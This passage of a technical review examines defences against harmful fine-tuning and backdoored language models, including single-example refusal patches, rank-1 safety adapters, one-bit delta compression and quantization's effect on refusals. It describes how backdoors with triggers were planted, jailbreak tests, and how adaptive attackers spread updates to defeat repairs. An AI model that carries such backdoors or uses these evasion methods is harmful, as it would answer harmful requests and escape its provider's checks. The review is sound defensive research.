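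Goel and colleagues obtained the risk score in two ways. One applies a small classifier to the model's internal state after it reads a prompt but before it writes anything. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the classifier scores the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time. The other uses an LLM judge to score the model's answers, which takes more computing time but can detect harm that depends on context. Neither is needed after training, so customers' requests take no longer.

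The tests covered five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the table gives the range of attack success rates across them. The fixed constraint is an earlier method that mainly protects the first few tokens of each answer.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed constraint | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 openly harmful examples | 96–97% | 4–14% | 2–9% |
| 100 examples with no openly harmful text | 4–23% | 1–20% | 1–16% |
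| Backdoor, with trigger | 10–95% | 9–46% | 4–18% |
| Backdoor, without trigger | 3–8% | 2–11% | 2–13% |

Most of the protection against openly harmful data seems to come from having a constraint at all. Adaptive weighting improved on the fixed constraint by less than 1 point in Llama 3.1 8B and not at all in Llama 3.2 3B, though it gained 8 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. Adaptive weighting helped much more against backdoors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate with the trigger fell from 94.7% to 42.3% with the fixed constraint and to 7.0% with the adaptive one.

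The defence helped less against data with no openly harmful text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the success rate only from 22.8% to 16.0%. This is to be expected, because the method tightens the constraint when it detects harm, and such data contains little that it can detect. Data screening is limited for the same reason.

A defence that penalises changes from the original model also preserves that model's faults. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 17.0% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the backdoor data without the defence lowered the rate to 3.3% for requests without the trigger, because the data included refusals of such requests. With the defence, that rate fell only to 12.3%. Adding the trigger then had little effect, raising the rate to 13.0%, but the defence had also prevented most of the drop in harmful answers.

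Every example in the main test was harmful, so the model had no useful task to learn, and a defence that blocked all learning would have done just as well. Goel and colleagues report that their method remained competitive on Alpaca and school mathematics, and those results matter as much to a provider as the 97%.

### Repairing a model with one example

In the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026, the provider briefly trains the finished model on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. This requires no change to the customer's training.

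To choose the example, they started with 256 candidate requests and looked for a small selection *w* that would minimise

KL(original ‖ patched) on harmful requests + KL(customised ‖ patched) on the customer's task + λ‖*w*‖².

The first term favours a patched model that handles harmful requests as the original did. The second favours one that does the customer's task as the customised model does, and the third limits the selection. Each candidate selection needs its own round of training before these terms can be calculated, which makes this a two-level problem. The search does not have to be repeated for every customer, because Zhang and colleagues used the same example throughout their main experiments. The patch takes ten passes over that example and a minute or two of GPU time.

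| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The patch hardly affected performance on the customers' tasks. When the training file combined school mathematics with 100 harmful examples, the patch changed mathematics accuracy by no more than 0.1 points in any of the three models. Zhang and colleagues also patched a GPT-4.1 model that had started to answer 12.4% of harmful requests after harmless database training. The rate fell to zero, although they had to use ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts.

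How well a repair works depends on the choice of examples. Training a broken Llama 2 model on a refusal about malware left the attack success rate at 16.4%, while training it on three general refusals brought the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Adding more examples gave little extra safety and lowered task performance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. They broke the gradient of the safety example into separate directions and found that the 20 strongest held between 86% and 95% of its total squared size, depending on the model. These directions also overlapped heavily with those from the full set of safety examples. If most refusals push the weights in similar directions, training on one can have much of the effect of training on hundreds. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions specific to safety,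 but the task scores suggest that a small step in shared directions does little damage to task performance.

The results for backdoors are more surprising, because Li and colleagues had failed to repair a backdoored Llama 3.2 3B with refusals. After the patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the harmful requests that contained the trigger, down from 92.7%.

A difference in the backdoors may explain this. Their model already refused every harmful request without the trigger, whereas Zhang and colleagues' backdoored models answered some of them (12.4% for Llama, 45.5% for Mistral and 58.2% for Qwen). Training those models on refusals therefore still produced a sizeable loss, and the correction could spread to triggered requests. Trying the patch on a model that refuses every harmful request until the trigger appears would be a harder and more useful test.

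### Repair without training

The single-example patch left Mistral and Qwen with lower attack success rates than the original models. The patched models may have been safer, or they may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind. Zhang and colleagues' main tests do not separate these explanations, but a study of another repair, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026), does. It scored models on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

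Their repair involves no training. They give the original aligned model harmful and harmless prompts, record its internal state after each one, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v*. For each weight matrix W that they want to change, they then compute

ΔW = λ *v* (*v*ᵀW).

In the original model, this change multiplies the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the internal signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones becomes 20% stronger. Han and Takahashi add the same stored change to every model fine-tuned from the original. The effect in these fine-tuned models is only approximate because fine-tuning has altered W.

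The method suits a multi-tenant service. ΔW has rank 1, so it works as an ordinary adapter that the provider can attach or remove. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the adapter needs 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a rank-16 adapter. On the small models, finding the direction took one or two minutes on a single GPU, and the provider needs to do it only once for each base model.

Han and Takahashi applied the patch to publicly available fine-tuned models. The table shows the average change in points, where a positive number is an improvement.

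| Base model | Refusing harm | Refusing cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patched models refused more harmful requests in every family, but they also refused more harmless ones. In the largest models, the losses cancelled out the gains. Individual failures are also not visible in the averages. Three of the eight small Llama models scored lower overall after patching.

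Fine-tuning lowered the small Qwen models' score for accepting harmless requests by 20 points but did not reduce their average safety score. The patch therefore mostly addressed the wrong problem, and it lowered the acceptance score a little further.

A harm score can be misleading. Another version of the method, which used a single direction for all layers at full strength, raised the small Qwen models' cyberattack score by 26.8 points, the largest gain in the study. But those models then accepted only 4.6% of the harmless test requests, so a customer would probably find them useless.

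The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Three LLM judges scored each answer by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. For the small models, using a single judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. One simpler method, RESTA, adds a full-sized safety correction to the weights. It matched the patch's average gain on the small Llama models and slightly increased their acceptance of harmless requests.

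### How strong the attackers are

The same defence can look good or poor depending on the attack. Lisa roughly halved the attack success rate when 30% of an Alpaca file was harmful, but left it at 63% to 69% against the 300 harmful examples that Goel and colleagues used. A provider that read only the first result would expect far more protection against a determined attacker than it would get.

Papers often make the attacker weaker by using a low learning rate. Huang and colleagues chose a low rate partly because it does not raise harmfulness much. A provider could sensibly do the same, since the model still learned its task. But OpenAI let customers change the learning rate, and Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples when they raised it.

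A second weakness is that the attacker usually knows nothing about the defence. Zhang and colleagues tried one attack aimed at their patch, in which the training data included the patch's own request with a compliant answer, and the patch still worked. They did not test an attacker who designs a whole dataset to survive the repair, and they leave defences against such attackers to future work. Han and Takahashi also do not claim that their patch withstands attackers who adapt to it.

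In some tests, the defender has an advantage that a real provider would lack. Huang and colleagues warn that a test means little if the provider already has the attacker's harmful data. Zhang and colleagues kept their safety examples separate from the test requests. Han and Takahashi also kept their prompts separate, but drew both sets from the same benchmarks, using about 60% of each to find the safety direction and the rest to test it. Their results show how well the patch handles new requests similar to those used to find the direction.

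These experiments also focus on attackers who want to remove refusals, either for all requests or behind a trigger. The main tests of the three 2026 defences did not include a model that recommends a particular drug or gives false medical advice. A provider could apply the single-example patch to every customised model, restore all their refusals, and still serve a model that advises against vaccines, like the one Yang and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-4o.

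## Compressing only the fine-tuning change: the 2024 one-bit experiment

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether compressing only the delta weakens fine-tuning attacks. They attacked four open models, reduced each delta to one bit per weight, and compared the results with the uncompressed models. In the two Llama 2 models, compression removed most of the behavior the attacks had added. The researchers call this a "free lunch" because a multi-tenant service would want to compress its deltas anyway to save memory.

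The compression method, BitDelta, comes from a separate team, James Liu and colleagues, who had published it nine months earlier to make serving cheaper.

### How BitDelta rounds a delta

For each weight matrix, BitDelta replaces the delta Δ with

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ),

where sign(Δ) is +1 or −1 in each position and α is a single number for the whole matrix. The scale α starts at the mean absolute value of the entries, which makes the total squared error as small as possible.

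Take a delta with four entries, (0.004, −0.001, 0.002, −0.003). Their mean absolute value is 0.0025, so the compressed delta is (0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0025, −0.0025). The largest entry shrinks, and the smallest grows to two and a half times its size. The squares of the original entries add up to 30 millionths and the squared errors to 5 millionths, so rounding loses about 17% of the delta's squared size. In general, the share lost is

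1 − (mean |Δ|)² / mean(Δ²).

This is zero if all the entries have the same magnitude, and about 36% if they follow a bell curve centred on zero.

BitDelta then freezes the signs and tunes the scales so that the compressed model's raw next-token scores match those of the fine-tuned model. A 7-billion-weight Llama has 224 of these matrices, so only 224 numbers need tuning. The BitDelta team used 800 short passages of general web text and could compress a 70-billion-weight model in about 10 minutes. Tuning recovered most of the loss on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where Llama 2-7B Chat scored 45.3 before compression, 41.1 with the starting scales and 45.0 with tuned ones. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) reports that performance drops steeply when the scale moves slightly away from the mean.

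The procedure does not separate harmful changes from useful ones. The tuning brings the compressed model's outputs closer to those of the attacked model, so any gain in safety is a side effect.

### Results for alignment breaking

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct. They trained all the weights instead of using adapters. In one attack, they trained for three epochs on 100 openly harmful examples. In the other, they copied the 2023 attack that uses ten examples with no openly harmful text, and trained for five epochs.

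They then gave each model 100 new harmful requests from the collection that had supplied the harmful training data. Each model answered them twice, once under a plain system prompt and once under a role-playing prompt that demands obedience. The table covers the 100-example attack under the plain prompt. It gives the average harm score assigned by GPT-4 and, in brackets, the share of answers that scored above 3.

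| Model | Original | Attacked | GPTQ | int8 | One-bit delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.10 (0%) | 3.34 (24%) | 3.34 (24%) | 3.35 (24%) | 1.13 (2%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.01 (0%) | 3.69 (26%) | 3.76 (28%) | 3.69 (26%) | 1.46 (7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.87 (37%) | 4.68 (93%) | 4.72 (94%) | 4.68 (93%) | 4.20 (69%) |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.88 (27%) | 1.95 (24%) | 2.02 (26%) | 1.93 (23%) | 1.92 (25%) |

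GPTQ and int8, which round the whole merged model, left the attack almost unchanged. The one-bit delta returned the smaller Llama model nearly to its original score.

Mistral still complied with 69% of the requests. The attack had raised that rate by 56 percentage points, and compression reversed 24 of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that Mistral is easier to break because its safety depends mainly on a fixed system prompt. Removing the delta entirely would still have left Mistral at its original 37%, because this defence cannot make a model safer than its base.

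The Qwen row provides little evidence about the defence because the attack did not work there. Under the role-playing prompt, the same attack had some effect, raising Qwen's score from 1.39 to 2.93, and compression lowered it to 1.33.

The attacks on Llama were also weak. Qi and colleagues had trained the same 7B model on 100 harmful examples, and its responses got the top harm score on 80% of requests. They trained for five epochs instead of three and used different test requests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. In this part of the experiment, compression undid attacks that had only partly worked, but it mostly failed against the one that had worked well.

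### Results for backdoors

The backdoor tests included stronger attacks. For the harmful backdoor, Liu and colleagues trained each model on 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers, plus 100 without the trigger that were paired with safe answers. For the targeted backdoor, they used 200 ordinary Alpaca instructions, half of which contained a trigger and had answers that opened with a fixed, harmless sentence.

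The table shows success rates before and after one-bit compression for the longest training run in each case. A score of exactly 3 counts as a success in the harmful backdoor columns.

| Model | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, no trigger | Targeted, with trigger | Targeted, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% → 0% | 9% → 0% | 95% → 9% | 54% → 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% → 1% | 5% → 0% | 62% → 13% | 39% → 11% |
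| Mistral 7B | 66% → 64% | 53% → 44% | 83% → 34% | 60% → 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% → 16% | 84% → 20% | 32% → 0% | 17% → 0% |

GPTQ and int8 again changed little. On the smaller Llama model, they left the targeted backdoor at 94%.

The harmful backdoor in the larger Llama model is the best evidence for the defence. The uncompressed model answered 65% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it, and after compression it answered almost none either way. The Qwen result is also impressive, although Qwen had no real backdoor. It answered more harmful requests without the trigger than with it, so the training had removed its refusals. That is odd, because 100 harmful examples alone had barely affected Qwen, and this file added 100 safe answers.

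Mistral is again the exception. Its harmful backdoor remained almost intact after compression. With the trigger, the compressed model's attack success rate rose from 34% after one epoch of training to 53% after two and 64% after five. The compressed Llama models stayed at 0% or 1% over the same range.

In the smaller Llama model, the planted sentence became about as common without the trigger as with it, so the targeted backdoor no longer depended on its trigger. But about one in nine ordinary answers still opened with that sentence, and in Mistral more than half did.

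### What the headline percentages mean

Liu and colleagues summarise the alignment-breaking result for Llama 2 7B as a reduction of up to 66.17%, which is the relative fall in the average score from 3.34 to 1.13. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the largest possible fall from 3.34 is 70%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the excess harm fell from 2.34 to 0.13, or by 94%, so the 66.17% figure understates the reduction. This result is also the best of the four for that model, which is why they write "up to".

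The success rate is easier to interpret, and it fell from 24 requests in 100 to 2.

A more serious problem is that some of the average scores and success rates cannot both be right. In the attacked Llama 2 13B, for example, a success rate of 26% allows an average score of at most 3.52 (3 plus twice 0.26), but the reported average is 3.69. The alignment-breaking results contain 32 pairs of average score and success rate for attacked models, counting the uncompressed and one-bit versions. In six of these pairs, the average is higher than the success rate allows. Three are for uncompressed Llama models and three are for Mistral.

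A different cut-off would not fix this. If only scores of 5 counted as successes, four of the six pairs would become possible, but others would become impossible. For example, if 27% of the original Qwen model's answers scored 5, its average would be at least 2.08, but its reported average is 1.88. The error could be in the scores, the success rates or both. All 48 corresponding pairs for the harmful backdoor fit their stated definition, so the problem seems limited to the alignment-breaking results.

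The inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion for Llama, because both measures fall sharply, but it matters a good deal for Mistral. After the 100-example attack, under the role-playing prompt, compression cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 33% but the average score only from 4.69 to 4.18, so most of the attack's effect is gone by the first measure and nearly all of it remains by the second.

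### The cost in correct answers

To estimate the loss in performance, Liu and colleagues measured closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA after fine-tuning the models on the attack data, on 2,000 Alpaca examples, or on TriviaQA. The table gives selected results as percentages. The TriviaQA rows are for models trained for three epochs.

| Model and training data | Original | Uncompressed | GPTQ | int8 | One-bit delta |
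|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 54.3 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, harmful backdoor | 54.3 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 48.2 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 54.3 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, TriviaQA | 63.9 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 63.5 |

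The smaller Llama model's largest relative loss was 9.9%, consistent with the under-10% loss reported in the paper's abstract. The larger model exceeded that figure, losing 13.0% after training on the backdoor data and up to 14.0% after training on TriviaQA.

Liu and colleagues also write that the loss is generally about the same as with full compression. This is true for Mistral and Qwen, but Llama 2 13B, the model that gained the most from the defence, also lost the most. With the backdoor data, it lost 8.9 points with one-bit compression, compared with 0.8 with GPTQ and 1.6 with int8.

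They blame the losses in the 13B model on numerical overflow, where some of the compressed model's output scores became too large for the computer to represent. If so, better code might reduce the losses. Overflow also raises a small doubt about the safety results for that model, because a garbled answer to a harmful request would probably get a low harm score. The compressed model still answered between 41% and 60% of the trivia questions correctly, depending on the training data, so not all of its answers can have been garbled.

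It is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy is hallucination. Training Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 56.0%, although such examples teach no trivia. Fine-tuning probably made the model more likely to give a short, direct answer, which helps on a test that counts only the first 32 tokens. If compression partly restores the original model's behavior, some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals or long-winded answers rather than false ones.

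### What an honest customer loses

The same compression applies to every customer. Training on TriviaQA raised Llama 2 13B's score from 54.3% to 66.4%, but compression lowered it to 57.5%, so a customer who had paid for that training would have kept about a quarter of the improvement. For Qwen and Mistral, the compressed models did slightly worse than the originals.

The targeted backdoor is also a useful stand-in for legitimate customisation, because the planted sentence was harmless and the model learned it from 100 examples. A bank might use a similar file to teach a model to open every answer about loans with a legal notice. A drop from 95% to 9% is a successful defence against an attacker, but it would mean that the bank's product no longer works.

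Other studies disagree on how much BitDelta reduces a model's performance. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found little loss in chat models but a large loss in specialised ones. WizardMath 7B fell from 55.2 to 45.6 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and a 7B coding model fell from 70.7 to 57.3 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the average score of four models for coding, safety, chat and mathematics fell only from 57.4 to 57.1, even without tuned scales.

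The amount of fine-tuning data may explain part of the disagreement. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. With more data, the average size of a delta entry rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and compression methods did worse as the deltas grew. They also compressed five heavily trained models with BitDelta, which erased an average of 56% of the gain from fine-tuning. One mathematics model's GSM8K score fell from 88.9 to 39.2. Their BitDelta figures are identical to those for plain one-bit rounding, which suggests that they did not tune the scales. Tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

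A provider can reduce the approximation error by using more bits per weight. BitDelta does this by running again on the error left by the first pass. In the four-entry example, that error is (0.0015, 0.0015, −0.0005, −0.0005), with a mean absolute value of 0.001. Adding a second layer of signs at that scale gives (0.0035, −0.0015, 0.0015, −0.0035), which lowers the squared error from 17% to about 3% of the squared size of the fine-tuning change. For 100 copies of a 7-billion-weight model, the second bit raises total memory from about 102 GB to 189 GB.

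Liu and colleagues tested 1 to 8 bits on Llama 2 13B. They report that two or three bits brought TriviaQA accuracy close to that of the uncompressed model, while attack success rose only slightly. This would be a much better trade-off than one bit, but they tested it only on this model, which is the one with the overflow problem.

The defence also suits only services that let customers train full models instead of adapters and that compute the delta from an aligned base, so that the delta does not include the safety training.

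### Why compression might undo an attack

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation with LogitLens, a method for reading a model's intermediate states. A language model normally turns its internal state into next-token scores only after the last layer. LogitLens applies that step to earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the model's likely answer at each layer.

The researchers ran harmful requests through Llama 2 7B and recorded the most common top tokens at layers 16 to 23 of its 32. In the original model, words typical of a refusal became more frequent in the deeper layers. The attacked model had fewer of these words, and after layer 20 its top tokens varied more from one request to the next. In the compressed model, the top tokens again resembled the original's. The results were the same for the harmful backdoor when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the compressed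 and uncompressed models looked alike, as expected if both still refuse.

Their interpretation is that the attacked model still recognises a harmful request but no longer connects it to a refusal, and that compression restores the connection. Later work supports their account of the damage. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) decoded answers directly from the middle layers of Llama 2 7B Chat. From about layer 20 onwards, answers decoded from the aligned model refused nearly all harmful prompts. After fine-tuning with a larger share of harmful data, the refusal rate was still below 20% at layer 30.

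The evidence about compression is weaker. The compressed model refuses harmful requests, so its late layers would probably resemble those of another model that refuses. The heat maps show where refusal words appear in one model, but not what caused them to return. Researchers could test the cause by copying internal states from one model to the other, as Guo and colleagues did with attacked and safe models.

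Other results do not fit the idea that compression removes harmful information in particular. The delta between Llama 2-7B and its chat version contains the safety training. When Ping and colleagues compressed this delta to one bit, the model kept what it had learned about safety. Its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, fell only from 59.5 to 59.3, compared with 41.7 for the base model.

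The result is more puzzling because the attacks are small. If larger deltas degrade more under compression, as Li and colleagues found, a delta from 100 examples should degrade little. Rounding error alone is not a good explanation either, because GPTQ and int8 probably change each weight by more than a short attack does, and the attack survived both.

One possible answer is that one-bit rounding also weakens the delta as a whole. Errors from rounding the full weights tend to cancel out, so the overall effect of the fine-tuning survives. In the four-entry example, however, the compressed delta keeps only 83% of the original delta's strength in its original direction, and the rest of the compressed delta is error in other directions. For entries that follow a bell curve, it keeps about 64%. If refusing depends on which of two first words is slightly more likely, losing a third of that strength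 could make a weakly attacked model refuse again. A strongly attacked model such as Mistral would have a larger margin.

An easy way to check this would be to multiply the delta by 0.64 without rounding it. If that worked equally well, the signs would have nothing to do with the defence, and a provider could choose whatever factor it wanted. Liu and colleagues did not include such a control. Its result would not be conclusive, because tuning the scales may restore some of the delta's strength, and Qwen's fall from 84% to 20% is a large effect for a weaker delta alone.

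### Attackers who know about the compression

None of the attacks in the 2024 experiment accounted for the compression. Liu and colleagues varied the number of epochs and examples, but used at most 150 triggered examples or 100 openly harmful ones without a trigger. The Mistral results already suggest that longer training can weaken the defence.

No one has published an attack designed to survive BitDelta, but there is one against a related repair. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also altered the delta without seeing the attacker's data. They split each delta matrix into directions, ordered by size, and deleted the two largest. After short attacks with up to 100 harmful examples, this restored refusal of 76% to 100% of harmful requests in four models. At that stage, the repair looked at least as good as one-bit compression.

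Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate when the adapter covered only the attention layers, but 74% when the adapter also covered the feed-forward layers, and 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three. When an attacker who knew about the repair spread the update over many directions, the repaired model refused nothing, and a safety classifier rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe.

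BitDelta keeps every direction in some form, so this attack may not carry over. Its own weakness is that it loses a larger share of a delta when the entries are more unequal in size. A customer has little control over this by uploading data alone, and more by also choosing the training settings, though nobody has measured how much more.

Lee and colleagues built a detector that inspects the delta to spot failed repairs. They based it on 75 harmless fine-tunes and set it to flag 5% of harmless adapters by mistake. It caught 3 of 14 failed repairs, and most of those it missed came from ordinary attacks. A provider would be safer testing the compressed model's answers directly than relying on this detector.

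No independent team appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment, so the results rest on one set of runs with 100 test requests each, on models that are now old. In the closest follow-up, Tan and colleagues quantise the whole fine-tuned model to 8 bits, which had no protective effect in the 2024 tests, but they add a safety goal to the rounding. For ordinary prompts, they tune the quantisation settings to keep the model's internal states close to the originals. For harmful prompts, they push the states towards the region the aligned model used for such requests.

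They tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it on Alpaca data that contained between 0% and 20% harmful examples. The repair lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6% and accuracy on the MMLU exam from 47.9% to 47.2%. It takes up to 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. However, it produces a complete 8-bit copy of the model for each customer, so a multi-tenant service would lose the shared base model that made one-bit deltas attractive.

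## Quantizing a safety-trained model when nobody is attacking

In the 2024 one-bit experiment, GPTQ and int8 copies of attacked models behaved almost exactly like the uncompressed versions. If ordinary quantization preserves harmful training that well, it might preserve safety training too. If so, a provider could test a model once at full precision and serve it in the cheapest format.

In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three leading models with five methods and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. A 4-bit model kept the trustworthiness of its original, and moderate quantization even improved some scores, including those for ethics and fairness. Quantization did serious damage only at around 3 bits, but they warned that ordinary performance scores did not reveal it. Later studies of smaller models found that such scores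 also missed damage at 4 bits.

### When quality holds but refusals fall

Teams that compress a model often check its general quality first and its safety later, if at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined whether a good quality score can justify skipping the safety tests. The study covers six models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion weights each. Kadadekar compared 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions with GGUF versions ranging from Q8_0, at about 8 bits per weight, down to Q2_K, at about 2. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The study tested 45 compressed models, not counting the six baselines.

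Three scores measured quality. BERTScore compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L measures how much wording the two share, and the third measures coherence. The safety tests used 468 prompts on refusals, truthfulness, social bias and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals).

Kadadekar calls a compressed model a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine models met this definition, and Mistral 7B at Q2_K just missed it.

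| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
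| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The table includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models. It leaves out the two made from Qwen 2.5 1.5B because their quality collapsed along with their safety, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF models did much better. According to an LLM judge, no GGUF version at Q4_K_M or above changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points, although one Q4_K_M model failed the wider safety review.

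The size of the largest losses is uncertain. The refusal figures in the table seem to come from a search for refusal phrases, because the judge measured changes of at most 57 points for any AWQ model and 51 for any GPTQ model. For Q3_K_S, the judge's largest change was 8.2 points, which would not count as a hidden danger. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, but this only indirectly supports figures from a phrase search.

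Software differences may also have affected the results. Kadadekar ran the GGUF models in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ models in other programs, and at least some of the baselines seem to be GGUF files. If the programs formatted prompts differently, that could change both quality and refusals. It might explain why the smallest Llama's quality rose by more than 8 points after it lost three-quarters of its bits, which would be strange if rounding were the only cause.

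Kadadekar also built a warning score from the way models word their refusals. Models that lost refusals tended to drop their standard opening and use more varied ones. The score flagged all ten models in the table and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. Kadadekar set its weights and cut-off using the same 45 models, so it may do worse on others. Computing the score also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, and a provider that has those could count the refusals directly.

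### How averages hide opposite changes

Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, which gave 36 pairs, and checked whether the two measures in each pair rose and fell together as precision changed. In every pair, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others. For example, the relationship between BERTScore and refusals was positive in three models and negative in three.

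Pooling the models can hide this, as an invented example shows:

| Precision | Model A quality | Model A refusals | Model B quality | Model B refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 80 | 90% | 70 | 60% |
| 4 bits | 78 | 80% | 71 | 50% |
| 3 bits | 76 | 70% | 72 | 40% |

Across all six versions, quality and refusals have a correlation of +0.88, mostly because Model A scores higher on both. Within Model B the correlation is −1, so anyone who chose a version of it by quality would pick the 3-bit one, which refuses least. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in the pooled data disappears or reverses within each group.

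The correlations differ in sign across the six models, but each is calculated from only a handful of versions, so a negative correlation is weak evidence of a real negative relationship in that model. Mixed signs would be likely even if quality and safety were unrelated, because all six models would then show the same sign only about 3% of the time. Whether the negative correlations are real or due to chance, quality would be a poor guide to safety.

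An average across models can conceal large changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Quantizing them to 4 bits barely changed the average share of harmless requests they refused, which went from 18.6% to 19.1%. But the share rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

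### Comparing rounding with random changes of the same size

If a model refuses less after 4-bit quantization, the cause could be the particular errors that rounding introduced, or it could be that any change of that size to the weights would have weakened its refusals. To find out which, researchers need to test both the quantized model and copies whose weights have been changed by the same amount in some other pattern.

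Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made such copies in November 2026. The study used Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, all in their chat versions. For each weight matrix W, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W,

so the 4-bit model is W + E. Kaya's comparison models included W − E, which reverses every error, and versions with the errors shuffled within small groups of weights. Others replaced E with random noise of the same overall size.

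Kaya first checked how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. The 8-bit models predicted ordinary text as well as the originals but gave different answers to most prompts, and the judge changed its label on 3% to 10% of them. These label changes mostly cancelled out. A few prompts that a model refused before quantization but answers afterward are therefore poor evidence of harm, and the overall rate is a better measure.

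There were two main tests. In the forced-start test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. In the jailbreak test, the model wrote its whole answer to each of 400 prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that complied.

| Test of the 4-bit version | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
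|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. Kaya also labelled 800 of the forced-start answers by hand and estimated the Qwen 2.5 increase at 19.4 points, with a range of 6 to 33. Many of those answers hit the length limit just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended to count them as harmless.

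The 4-bit version of Llama also had a 5.7-point higher refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Its apparent improvement therefore seems to come from refusing that style more often, not from detecting harmful requests better.

Kaya then ran the comparison models on the two combinations that had shifted:

| Change to the weights | Qwen 2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
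|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
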